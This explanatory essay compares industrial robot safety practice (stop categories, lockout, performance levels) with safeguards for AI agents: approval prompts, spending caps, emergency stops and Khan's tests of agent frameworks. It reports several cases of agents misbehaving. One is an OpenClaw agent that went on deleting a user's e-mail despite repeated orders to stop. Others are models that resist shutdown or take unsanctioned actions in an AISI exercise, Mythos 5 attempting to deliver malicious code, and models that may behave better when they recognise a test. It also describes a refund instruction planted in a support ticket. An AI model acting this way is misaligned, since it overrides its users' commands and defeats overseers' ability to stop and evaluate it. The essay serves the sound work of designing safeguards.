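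A person who clicks through prompts adds almost nothing to an automatic check. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it let through. If people had behaved the same way with both checks in place, the two would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

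A check that refers doubtful actions to a person has the same weakness. In Yan's study, one group had a model that allowed some actions and escalated the rest. It escalated all seven cases of overreach, but participants then approved 46% of them. Auto mode usually avoids this problem by blocking the action and telling the agent to find a safer way. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

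Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and another model graded the harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

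### Bypassed guards

Factory workers also bypass safeguards that get in their way. The German accident insurers questioned about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines for *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006). They found that workers had bypassed over a third of the safeguards on metalworking machines, according to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. IFA still describes the study as the only systematic investigation of the subject.

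DGUV's own survey, from 2020 to 2022, is newer but less thorough. The 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals, estimated that people bypass safeguards on 27.2% of machines, including 10% where the bypass is permanent. In woodworking and metalworking, the estimate was 39.6%. These figures are impressions from a short questionnaire, so comparing them with the older study can't show whether bypassing has declined. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) cites an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from bypassed safeguards.

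Respondents most often said that people bypass safeguards when troubleshooting and clearing faults (63.3%), because workers need to see the machine move and the guard prevents it. About 45% said that people frequently or permanently bypass movable guards, but only 15% said so of devices such as light curtains, which interfere less with the work. Accidents from bypassing were also more common where superiors tolerated it, occurring in 36.8% of those companies compared with 17.9% of the others.

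Users of coding agents behave similarly. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

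The German findings suggest that a deployer should ask why people bypass the prompts before forbidding it. If troubleshooting requires a hundred clicks, the shop's developer will switch the prompts off and may forget to switch them on again. A separate test account with copied data would remove the reason to switch them off. The comparison is limited because German machine makers must avoid giving workers an incentive to bypass a guard, whereas makers of coding agents provide the bypass as a setting.

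### Attention, tolerance and the person harmed

Approval prompts and enabling devices both prevent action when the person does nothing. An unanswered prompt leaves the refund unpaid, just as a released switch leaves the robot arm at rest. They differ when the person is present but inattentive. An enabling device has to be held continuously, and suddenly letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot. A prompt needs only a click, so the person can approve an action by reflex. That click may also start a script that produces thousands of effects, and the employee can't take it back by letting go.

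A closer copy of a robot's manual mode would have the payment service accept refunds only while an employee holds down a button, with at most one refund every 30 seconds and the details on the screen. The slow pace matters as much as the button, because at 5 refunds a second even a quick release would come too late. But this would take up the employee's whole day. Robot integrators use manual mode for programming and repairs, not for production, so robot safety offers little support for step-by-step approval as the normal way to run an agent. Step-by-step approval makes more sense in an agent's first days or after a change to its tools.

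Limits on a robot's force are based on measurements of pain, but caps on an agent have no comparable basis. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person first felt pain. The limits are still partly a convention. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that pain began below the specification's limits but became unbearable only above them. The representative value was the upper quartile of the measurements, by which point about three quarters of the people had felt pain. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* warns that the limits for impacts may also have gaps. But engineers can repeat such measurements and correct the limits.

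No such table exists for lost data, money or privacy. The shop based its limit of €1,000 a day on its own accounts and what it can afford to lose. That limit doesn't measure the harm to a customer who can't pay the rent because a €90 refund went missing. Privacy loss doesn't even have a unit. The shop can limit how many records its agent may read in a day, but a record of an order for a pregnancy test can reveal far more than one for socks. The shop can defend a cap as a business decision, but it shouldn't describe effects below the cap as harmless.

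The programmer who holds an enabling device is also the person the arm would hit. In the shop, however, the employee who approves a refund loses nothing if it is wrong, and the customer whose address the agent changes never sees the approval prompt. The shop can sometimes ask the person who would bear the harm instead. Before changing an address, it could write to the customer's existing e-mail address and wait for a confirmation, since the customer knows whether the request is genuine and has a reason to read the message. The accountant, who has to explain any losses, could approve refunds. This doesn't work when the harm falls on many people at once, or on someone the shop can't contact.

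### Approval for irreversible effects

These results favour reserving approval for the few actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 250 actions a day would produce two approval prompts instead of 250. At 33 seconds each, reading them would take about a minute instead of over two hours. An employee would then have time to open the order and check it.

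The prompt should state the action's consequence and whether anyone can reverse it. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show how recoverable an action is, so that users don't treat all actions of one type as equally risky. In the shop, a useful prompt for the recall notice would say that the agent is about to e-mail 2,000 customers and that nobody can unsend the messages, and it would list the products the notice names.

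There are good objections to this. Someone has to decide which effects are irreversible, and Anthropic's estimate relied on its own model to do so. The shop should instead keep a fixed list, by tool and amount, that the agent can't change. Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful one, as with the invoice file, so the prompt has to show the steps that led to the action. Employees who rarely see prompts may also stop paying attention to them, if they come to assume that the agent is always right. None of the studies above tested people who saw two prompts a day about their own company's money. The case for rare approvals therefore rests on how badly frequent ones work, and on the one experiment in which refusals declined as the number of prompts increased.

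The shop could easily test this by occasionally adding a false request, such as a recall notice for a product it doesn't sell, and recording whether the employee refuses it. The mail server would have to discard any false message an employee approved. If employees approve most of the false requests, the shop should take that action away from the agent and give it to staff.

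## Stopping the agent and restarting it

Approval prompts and caps deal with one action at a time. If an agent is already doing damage, its deployer has to stop everything at once, including work that no longer depends on the model. Robot standards distinguish several kinds of stop and regulate the restart as strictly as the stop. Software for building agents also has stop functions, but a 2026 test of six widely used products found that none stopped everything a user would expect.

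### Emergency, protective and normal stops

ISO sets separate requirements for normal, protective and emergency stops. An operator makes a normal stop with the ordinary controls to end a shift or change a tool. A safeguard triggers a protective stop, for example when someone crosses a light curtain, which may happen many times an hour in a busy cell. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, usually with a red button, and it overrides all other functions in every operating mode.

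Machine builders also classify stops by what happens to the power, using categories from IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

| Category | What happens | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power at once and the brakes stop the arm | Emergency stop, serious fault in the controls |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm to a halt, then lose power | Emergency stop, protective stop |
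| 2 | The motors slow the arm to a halt and keep their power | Protective stop during loading, normal stop |

A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. Each joint's brake then acts by itself, so the arm may leave its path and hit something. A category 1 stop cuts the power only after the arm has stopped, so the motors can keep the arm on its path while it slows down. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, so a safety function has to check that the arm stays still and cut the power if it moves. This check, called monitored standstill, lets a worker load a part beside the arm without a full shutdown and start-up each time. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so that the motors end up without power.

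Even then, some energy remains in the machine. OSHA lists capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders as places where it can persist, and warns that an arm may drop on a worker if a hydraulic line loses pressure.

An emergency stop does not replace safeguards, because somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button. Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second and a colleague needs one second to press the button. If the robot then takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, the arm travels 1.25 metres. A light curtain would cut this to 0.25 metres, because it triggers the stop without waiting for a person. A worker already pinned by the arm may not be able to reach the button. Machine safety standards therefore treat the emergency stop as a complementary measure, which integrators add to the safeguards without weakening them. Agents can also leave people little time to react,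 as when PocketOS lost its production database in nine seconds.

### How much one button stops

The integrator has to decide which equipment each stop button controls. ISO calls this the button's span of control. OSHA notes that the restricted spaces of neighbouring robots can overlap, so one robot may hit someone working on another. A button that stops only one of these robots is dangerous because the person who presses it will assume that the whole area is safe. Conveyors and clamps can also injure people after the arm has stopped.

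A button that stops the whole factory has drawbacks too. People hesitate to press it if it halts forty machines, and an abrupt stop may create a new hazard elsewhere, for example at an oven. The integrator usually has to choose a scope in between and label each button with what it stops.

### Reset, restart and lockout

After an emergency stop, a person resets the button and then starts the machine with a separate command. The reset only permits a start. If resetting the button also started the machine, someone resetting it on one side of a cell could set the arm moving next to a colleague on the other side.

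The accident in which a worker cleaned a sensor and the robot resumed shows why a restart needs a deliberate command. OSHA lists, among the possible causes, a lack of safeguards to stop the robot and keep it from restarting. On the accident in which a colleague tripped a power switch, OSHA says that switching on the power should never by itself make a robot move.

For repairs, American employers must follow a stricter procedure called lockout/tagout, under the regulation 29 CFR 1910.147. Workers shut the machine down, disconnect its energy sources and attach their own padlocks and name tags to the switches. They release any stored energy and then try to start the machine, to confirm that it stays off. Normally only the worker who attached a lock may remove it. OSHA lists the lack of a lockout as a possible cause of the sensor accident.

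### Asking the model to stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, let an open-source agent called OpenClaw go through her personal e-mail. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed, but it began deleting messages. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of Yue ordering the agent by instant message to stop. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she gave the order twice in different words. The agent kept deleting messages until she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed its processes. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a message in which Yue told the agent afterwards that nothing else had made it stop.

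Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives Yue's explanation. The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent runtime shortens the conversation to fit the model's limited working memory, and the instruction to wait was lost. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and Yue called relying on it a "rookie mistake", as *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) also reports. She was not certain that compaction was the whole cause, because she had earlier deleted instructions telling the agent to be proactive and thought she might have missed one.

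All these accounts rest on Yue's own posts, and they differ on the damage. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted e-mails and IBTimes UK thousands, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" them. Compaction may explain why the agent started deleting e-mails, but not why it ignored the later orders. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told Yue OpenClaw has a built-in command that responds to a plain "stop". If they were right, her messages may not have triggered it because of their wording, and nobody should have to find the right wording in an emergency.

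A message telling the model to stop works only if the model reads it, ranks it above the task and acts on it. Yue killed the processes, which stopped the program that was making the deletions. She might also have been able to revoke the agent's access through her e-mail provider, which could have worked even if the agent had been running on a computer she couldn't reach. Some published experiments have found that models may resist shutdown, which is another reason not to rely on their cooperation.

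After the incident, the agent apologised and saved the approval rule to its permanent memory. The rule is now less likely to be lost during compaction, but it is still an instruction to the model, like a line in a robot's task program.

### What agent frameworks leave running

Developers often build an agent runtime from a framework, a ready-made library that can pause the agent for approval, cancel its work or set a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these functions stop the agent's effects as well as its program. The study sets four conditions:

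1. While a person is deciding on an approval, no effect under the agent's stop controls happens.
2. A rejected effect never happens.
3. When the agent resumes after a pause, no effect happens twice.
4. Once the framework has reported a cancellation or timeout, no further effect happens.

An effect counts as having happened once the tool can no longer undo it by itself, for instance once it has handed over an e-mail for delivery. Khan wrote small test workflows that recorded the time of each effect. The workflows used no AI model, so any failure came from the framework. The table shows where effects happened despite the stop.

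| Framework | During an approval pause | Repeated on resuming | After cancellation | At a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No such pause | Not tested | Yes | Yes, before a late error |

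The approval failure occurs when an agent does two things at once. Suppose the online shop's agent asks to refund €300 and at the same time e-mails the customer that the money is on its way. The framework pauses the refund but sends the e-mail. If an employee then rejects the refund, the customer has already been told to expect it. Answering faster doesn't help, because the e-mail goes out in the same step that creates the pause. CrewAI avoids this failure only because it asks for a person's feedback after a tool has run, when the action has already taken effect.

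Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 effects scheduled alongside the approval happened during the pause. None of the 363 effects that came after the approval on the same path did, nor did any of the 331 parallel effects scheduled for a later step. A developer can therefore avoid much of this problem by placing an approval directly before every action that needs one, rather than relying on one pause to stop everything.

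Both versions of LangGraph repeat completed actions because they restart the interrupted step from the beginning. If a step pays a refund and then pauses for approval to notify the customer, granting that approval can cause a second payment. LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour. The three frameworks that passed this test keep a record of completed work.

Cancellation failed most often when a tool ran on a worker thread, which runs separately from the main program. The framework reported that the run had ended, but the tool finished its job anyway. In LangGraph.js, this happened even without a separate thread.

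The frameworks handled timeouts differently. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan set one from outside, and their effects still happened after it expired. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late work had finished. OpenAI's framework rejected a time limit on a type of tool it could not interrupt, which seems the best response if a developer would otherwise rely on a limit that doesn't work.

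### How often this happens

Khan tested whether real models trigger the approval failure by running four of them on unmodified LangGraph, using three tasks likely to produce it. The workflow placed the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. The action happened during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with the DeepSeek model. Whenever a model requested the risky combination of actions, the framework carried out the consequential one too early.

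The 215 runs are good evidence that the failure can occur with real models, but not that it occurs in 18% of ordinary work, because Khan chose both the tasks and the workflow layout. On a separate customer-service benchmark, GPT-4o and a Claude model produced 71 sets of tool calls that included a consequential action, and none paired it with a harmless lookup in the way the main experiment did. However, GPT-4o requested two or more changes at once in 9 of its 52 sets.

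The type of job seems to matter a lot. Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each required two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying people, and it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Refunding a customer and sending a message are also independent actions, so the shop should expect the problem. GPT-4o is old by late 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

An attacker can also trigger the failure. Khan planted a refund instruction in a support ticket and ran four models on it 100 times each. The models requested the risky combination in 121 of the 400 runs, and in all 121 the refund went through during the pause.

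Khan found 13 public reports of related failures from users of these frameworks, but none described an action that took effect while someone was deciding on an approval. Users may not notice when this happens, but for now the evidence for it comes from Khan's experiments.

### A gate outside the runtime

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every effect must pass through. A tool submits the effect with the name of the run, a fixed name for the effect and whether it needs approval. The gate blocks the effect if someone has cancelled the run or rejected the effect, or if the same effect has already gone through. Otherwise it releases the effect, unless it needs approval, in which case the gate holds it. The tool acts only after a release, so a worker thread left running after a cancellation can keep calculating but can't pay anyone.

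A refund has to keep the same name when the agent retries it, or the gate will treat the retry as a new refund. This happens if the runtime generates a new name for each attempt. The shop can prevent it by naming each refund after its order. Using only the order would also block a legitimate second refund for another item in the same order, but staff would see that refusal and could correct it.

With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs produced an effect during the pause. In a small customer-service test, the gate also released all 20 legitimate changes, with a median added delay of 1.1 milliseconds per change in conversations that lasted over half a minute. If its decisions must survive a crash, the gate must save them to disk first, which took roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds in a separate test, still a trivial delay for a refund.

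All of this works only if every effect goes through the gate, and a single tool that a developer forgets to connect can bypass it. Khan suggests using the operating system to block all network connections from the tools except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time someone uses it. Tools that act through shared files or memory need further restrictions.

Khan claims no guarantee beyond this condition. The mathematical proofs cover a model of the gate's decision rules, and tests check the actual program against that model. The gate cannot reverse an effect it has released or detect whether the person who approved a refund was paying attention. If the gate fails, the tools have to wait, so the shop's refunds stop and none go through unchecked.

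### A stop plan for the shop's agent

The shop can give its agent all three kinds of stop. For a normal stop, the runtime finishes the current message and accepts no more. For a protective stop, a program suspends the payment key when the agent reaches 25 unchecked refunds, but the agent keeps reading mail and drafting replies. For an emergency stop, any employee can press a button that withdraws all the agent's access. The button should work from a phone and must not depend on the agent's mailbox or the computer the agent runs on.

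Monitored standstill has a fairly close counterpart in software. The shop can pause the agent and leave its credentials valid while a gate holds back all of its actions. If the payment service or database then receives a request that bypassed the gate, a program triggers the emergency stop.

Suppose the shop has also added a sub-agent, a second agent that the first one starts to handle part of a job. The emergency stop then has to cover at least the following:

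| Covered by the stop | What the stop program does | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Payment key | Revokes it first | Refunds the payment service has already accepted |
| Mail login | Revokes it and freezes the outgoing queue | Messages already delivered |
| Database login | Disables it and closes open connections | Changes already saved |
| Scheduled jobs and retries | Suspends them | Jobs handed to another company |
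| Sub-agents and other copies | Revokes their credentials too | Credentials that someone issued separately |
| Agent runtime and model access | Shuts them down last | Scripts running on other computers |

Revoking the payment key comes first because money is hard to recover. Shutting down the model first would prevent new decisions, but a script it had already started could keep paying refunds. Like the energy stored in a pressurised cylinder, queued jobs can still take effect after the rest of the system has stopped.

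Revoking access may not take effect immediately. Disabling a database login often leaves existing connections open, and some services issue access tokens that work until they expire, perhaps an hour later. Unless the halt after 25 unchecked refunds works, the shop's limit of 14 refunds a minute would allow 840 refunds, worth €33,600, in that hour. The shop should use a payment service that checks on every call whether a key is still valid.

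The stop program needs administrative access to several services, which makes it a target for attackers. It should be able to withdraw credentials but not create or restore them. An attacker who took it over could then interrupt the shop's business but couldn't use it to pay anyone.

### Stops that leave work half done

An arm bolted to the floor can safely lose power in most positions because its brakes hold it. A walking robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power can make it fall on the person the stop is meant to protect. It also has to keep making small movements to stay standing, which complicates monitored standstill.

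ISO 10218-2 does not cover the mobility of robots on mobile platforms. An ISO working group has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay stable. Makers of such robots generally try to get them into a safe posture before cutting the power. Agility Robotics announced a category 1 stop for its humanoid Digit in 2025. Boston Dynamics gives its four-legged robot Spot one stop that makes it sit down first and another that cuts the motors immediately. A controlled stop needs working balance software, so the immediate cut is still needed as a fallback, and people have to stay out of the area where the robot could fall.

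Stopping an agent partway through a task can also leave things in a bad state. Suppose a shop's agent is merging a customer's two accounts. It moves the orders to the new account, copies the address and then closes the old account. If it stops after the first step, the orders are in the new account but the delivery address is still in the old one.

A database transaction solves this problem by grouping several changes so that the database saves either all of them or none. If the connection breaks before the agent commits the changes, the database undoes them. The shop's developer should build one tool that merges accounts in a single transaction, rather than let the agent make each edit separately. The transaction should also be short, because if it stays open while the model generates its next step, it may lock the customer's records and keep staff from using them.

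Transactions don't normally extend to other companies' systems. A refund may involve marking the order in the database, paying through the payment service and e-mailing the customer. If the agent stops after paying but before it marks the order, the database will show that the customer is still owed money. The shop can reduce the damage by having the refund tool record each planned refund before paying it and the result afterwards. Staff can then find every refund with no recorded result and check it with the payment service.

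Some completed steps can be reversed by a compensating action, such as reopening a cancelled order. Khan points to two systems that do this for agents. Atomix delays the effects it can hold back and compensates for those that have already happened, and SagaLLM brings compensation to plans that involve several agents. But nobody can unsend an e-mail, and a customer may not return a refund. Khan's gate doesn't provide compensation, so if a payment has separate steps for reserving and collecting the money, and someone rejects the collection, the reservation stays in place until something cancels it.

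A compensating action also changes outside systems, so it needs credentials, which the agent no longer has after an emergency stop. A small fixed program with its own limited access could reopen orders or cancel queued refunds instead. It should not use the model to choose what to undo, since the model's judgement may have caused the problem.

The equivalent of a category 1 stop would block new effects at once, allow perhaps ten seconds for effects already in progress to finish, and then revoke the credentials. New effects should be blocked first because an agent stuck in a loop at 5 refunds a second could issue 50 more in ten seconds, worth €2,000. For payments, the shop should probably revoke the key immediately and accept some half-finished work, because staff can correct the shop's records more easily than they can recover money.

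### Who may restart the agent

Many servers run a supervisor, a program that restarts other programs when they crash. If the shop's developer kills the agent's process, the supervisor may restart it within seconds, and a job queue may retry whatever the agent was doing. The robot that resumed when its sensor was clean restarted in much the same way. The stop therefore has to disable the supervisor and the retries, and restoring a network connection or a password must not start the agent.

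The shop could let its developer reset the stop after finding and correcting the cause, but require the accountant to approve the restart. The accountant would first check the unfinished refunds and remove requests that staff had settled in the meantime. The developer would then issue new credentials, in case someone had copied the old ones. The developer would also cancel the interrupted runs, because some frameworks repeat completed steps when they resume a run. For the first day, an employee could approve each refund. OpenAI's staff put its package server back into use before they understood the break-in, which shows the risk of restarting too soon.

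The shop can also copy lockout for repairs. While the developer changes the agent's tools and the accountant checks the refunds, each places a named hold on the agent, and it can't start until both have removed their own. A digital hold is weaker than a padlock because an administrator can usually clear it with a few clicks. The shop should prevent the agent from clearing holds and require a second person to confirm before anyone removes someone else's. Before starting work, the developer should copy the last step of lockout by trying a small refund with the agent's old key and checking that the payment service refuses it.

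## Testing whether the safeguards work

Before a repair, the shop's developer tries a small refund with the agent's old key to check that the payment service refuses it. Robot engineers also try out every safeguard, but as the last step in showing that it works. They first set a required level of reliability, design the safeguard to keep working if a part breaks, and calculate how often it will still fail. An agent's deployer can copy the design and the trial. The calculation is harder to copy because it needs failure rates, which engineers have for relays but not for programming mistakes or an AI model's judgement.

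### Failure rates and the installed cell

The risk graph assigns each safety function a required performance level from a to e. ISO 13849-1 links each level to an average rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave the function unable to protect anyone. A light curtain that stops the arm for no reason has also failed, but that failure is not dangerous.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a failure in continuous use |
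|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

These figures only make sense for large groups of machines, because no robot runs for 1,140 years. If 1,000 cells ran continuously for a year, each with a protective stop at the weak end of level d, about nine of those stops would fail dangerously.

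The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d for safety functions in general. The new edition gives each function its own default level. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the default is d for the protective stop, the enabling function and the limit on reduced speed, but only c for the emergency stop. The emergency stop's default is probably lower because it serves as a backup to other safeguards. A designer who departs from a default must do a more extensive risk assessment.

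Engineers then check the finished cell in two ways. Verification checks that a safeguard meets its specification, and validation checks that it suits its actual use. A light curtain that stops the arm within the specified 0.4 seconds can still fail validation if somebody mounted it too close to the robot. Part 2 of the standard (ISO, 2025) lists the settings of safety functions, guards, protective devices and contact limits among the things to verify and validate. Engineers break the curtain's beam at several heights and time how long the arm takes to stop when carrying the heaviest workpiece. They also create faults on purpose, for example by disconnecting one of two signal wires to see whether the arm stops and stays stopped.

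OSHA wants the integrator to run a site acceptance test before the first start-up, and the employer to verify it. A cell that worked in the integrator's workshop may behave differently with the factory's power supply and neighbouring machines. The employer then has to repeat some checks periodically, including those of stopping performance and safety distances, and should keep records of the results.

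### Single faults, second channels and robot classes

Suppose a single relay cuts the power to the robot's motors, and relays of this type fail dangerously once in 100 years on average. The rate is 1 / (100 × 8,760), or 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is level c. ISO 13849-1 caps the average time to dangerous failure at 100 years for a single relay without monitoring, however good the relay, so this design cannot reach level d.

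One way to reach it is to have the control system test the relay automatically. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous faults in time, the rate falls to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, plus an allowance for faults in the test circuit. This design, a single channel with automatic tests, is category 2.

The other way is to add a second relay, so that either one can cut the power. No single fault can then disable the stop. This property, called single-fault tolerance, defines category 3. The benefit is smaller than you would get by multiplying the two relays' low failure probabilities, because an overheated cabinet could damage both at once. If 2% of failures affect both relays, those failures alone add 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour to the failure rate.

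The 2011 edition required category 3 as well as level d. Ferraro, Freda and Pera explain in *New standards for industrial robots* (2025) that under the new edition, a robot's safety functions can reach level d without a second channel if their rate of dangerous failure is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one failure in about 258 years. The tested relay in the example would qualify, provided its test circuit added little to the rate. In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft, safety specialists at the automation company KEBA wonder whether single-channel designs will spread to other industries. The change seems reasonable for relays with a long record, but it makes protection depend more on the calculation being right, because a second channel helps even when engineers have underestimated how often the first one fails.

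The new edition also relaxes the requirements for very weak robots. A Class I robot has moving parts that weigh at most 10 kg, a tool that moves at no more than 250 mm per second, and an arm that can press with no more than 50 newtons. The robot's mechanics must impose these limits without help from any safety function. All other robots are Class II. According to Ferraro and colleagues, 50 newtons is below the onset of pain for every body area in the Mainz study. The safety functions of a Class I robot therefore need only level b.

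An integrator who fits a Class I robot with a dangerous tool may still need a higher level for the whole application. Ferraro and colleagues work through an example of a stop that depends on both the robot (level b) and its gripper (level c). Without exact failure rates, the combined stop can't be rated above b.

The same reasoning helps with the shop's agent even without failure rates. If its emergency stop needs a phone, a stop program and the payment service, it fails when any one of them does. The protection against deleted records is better because it fails only if the agent's database login gains permission to delete and the agent also reaches the backup. But if one administrator password opens both the database and the backup, anyone who steals it can defeat both protections, much as one overheated cabinet can disable both relays.

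### Mistakes in design and software

A relay fails at random because it wears out, and manufacturers can estimate the rate from thousands of similar relays. Engineers call mistakes in a design, program, setting or instruction systematic faults. These are present from the start and cause a failure whenever the right conditions occur. Knight Capital's router had contained one for seven years, since someone changed its order counter and nobody retested it. Neither replacing the server with an identical one nor adding a second server running the same code would have helped.

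IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, prescribes methods for specifying, designing, reviewing, testing and changing software, rather than requiring developers to calculate a failure rate for such mistakes. The methods become stricter as the required safety integrity level (SIL) rises. SIL 2 corresponds to performance level d. Developers have to trace each safety requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it, and somebody independent of the project assesses the result. Meeting these requirements shows that the developers took suitable care, but it doesn't measure how often the software will fail.

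This procedure is hard to apply to an AI model because developers train the model instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so a reviewer has no complete specification to compare it with. The older standard offers little guidance on this. Its tables list AI as a technique for correcting faults and advise against using it at SIL 2 and above.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission addressed the gap in a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It classifies uses of AI by how they relate to the safety function. The examples on the right apply this classification to the shop.

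| Where the AI is | Example |
|---|---|
| Inside the safety function | A second model decides whether to block a deletion |
| Used only to develop the safety function | A model drafts firewall rules, which the developer reviews and tests |
| Outside, but able to affect the safety function | The agent sends so many requests that the program enforcing the refund limit slows down |
| Outside, and separated well enough not to affect it | The agent runs in a sandbox, and the payment service enforces the limits |

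A second scale rates the AI technology itself by whether existing safety standards cover it fully, cover it only with additional methods, or leave gaps that no known method fills. A large language model that judges open-ended requests probably belongs in the last group. A technical report cannot set requirements, so the two organisations planned a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to add them along with guidance and worked examples.

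*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that combines these uses. During design, a language model turns the text of safety standards into a formula for the minimum distance between a person and a robot, and engineers have to verify the formula. In operation, fixed logic on two redundant computers compares the measured distance with this minimum and stops the arm if the person is too close.

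Huang and colleagues describe this as a path towards category 3 and level d. The language model is not involved at this stage, but a neural network still has to find the person in the camera image, so the safety function contains AI. The second computer protects against a broken chip, but if both computers run the same network, they will miss the same person.

### How much testing would be enough

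If nobody can calculate a failure rate from an agent's parts, a deployer might try to measure it. Suppose each trial is independent and fails with probability *p*. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is

*(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)*

If an agent fails each independent trial with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* trials falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*. If the shop's agent handles 300 test e-mails without a mistake, it could still be making a mistake in one e-mail out of 100.

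Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of level d, takes about 3 million hours without a failure. One copy of the agent would need 342 years. A thousand copies could do it in 125 days, but only if their work was as varied as the real work and nobody changed the agent in the meantime. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Relay makers can rely on component data, but nothing comparable exists for an agent.

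The failures of 2026 provide some measured rates, but these are hard to use. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, or 8.2%. The 95% confidence interval is about 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs are treated as independent, but later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent and the true uncertainty is greater.

The average also hides large differences between the seven models tested. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 was responsible in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The other five models were responsible in none of their 44 runs. The 8.2% average depends mostly on how many runs AISI gave Mythos 5.

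A later experiment shows that such a figure can be a poor guide to the next model's behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The rate for Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, was 0.3%, which is 200 times lower than Mythos 5's.

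Two models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, never attempted delivery. But when GPT-5.5 held back, it mainly cited a practical obstacle in its reasoning, rather than the harm or the rules. Its clean record may therefore reflect the difficulty of the exercises more than the model itself, and might not last where attacking is easier.

Unlike a relay, a model may recognise that it is being tested. If it thinks its conduct is under test, it may behave better than it would in real use, which makes the measured attack rate too low. If it thinks everything around it is simulated, it may attack more readily, which makes the rate too high. In the same experiment, Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that its conduct might be under test, while newer Anthropic models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models have improved or have become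 better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. In a separate evaluation of two Claude models, AISI saw no spontaneous sabotage of safety research, but could not rule out that the models behaved well because they noticed the test.

Asking the model is not a reliable check either. Järviniemi and colleagues separately asked models whether the attack would harm a real person. In a replication of the original incident, most models carried on with the attack in situations where they answered yes to that question. A questionnaire would have made these models look safer than their behaviour showed them to be.

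### Testing the limits instead of the model

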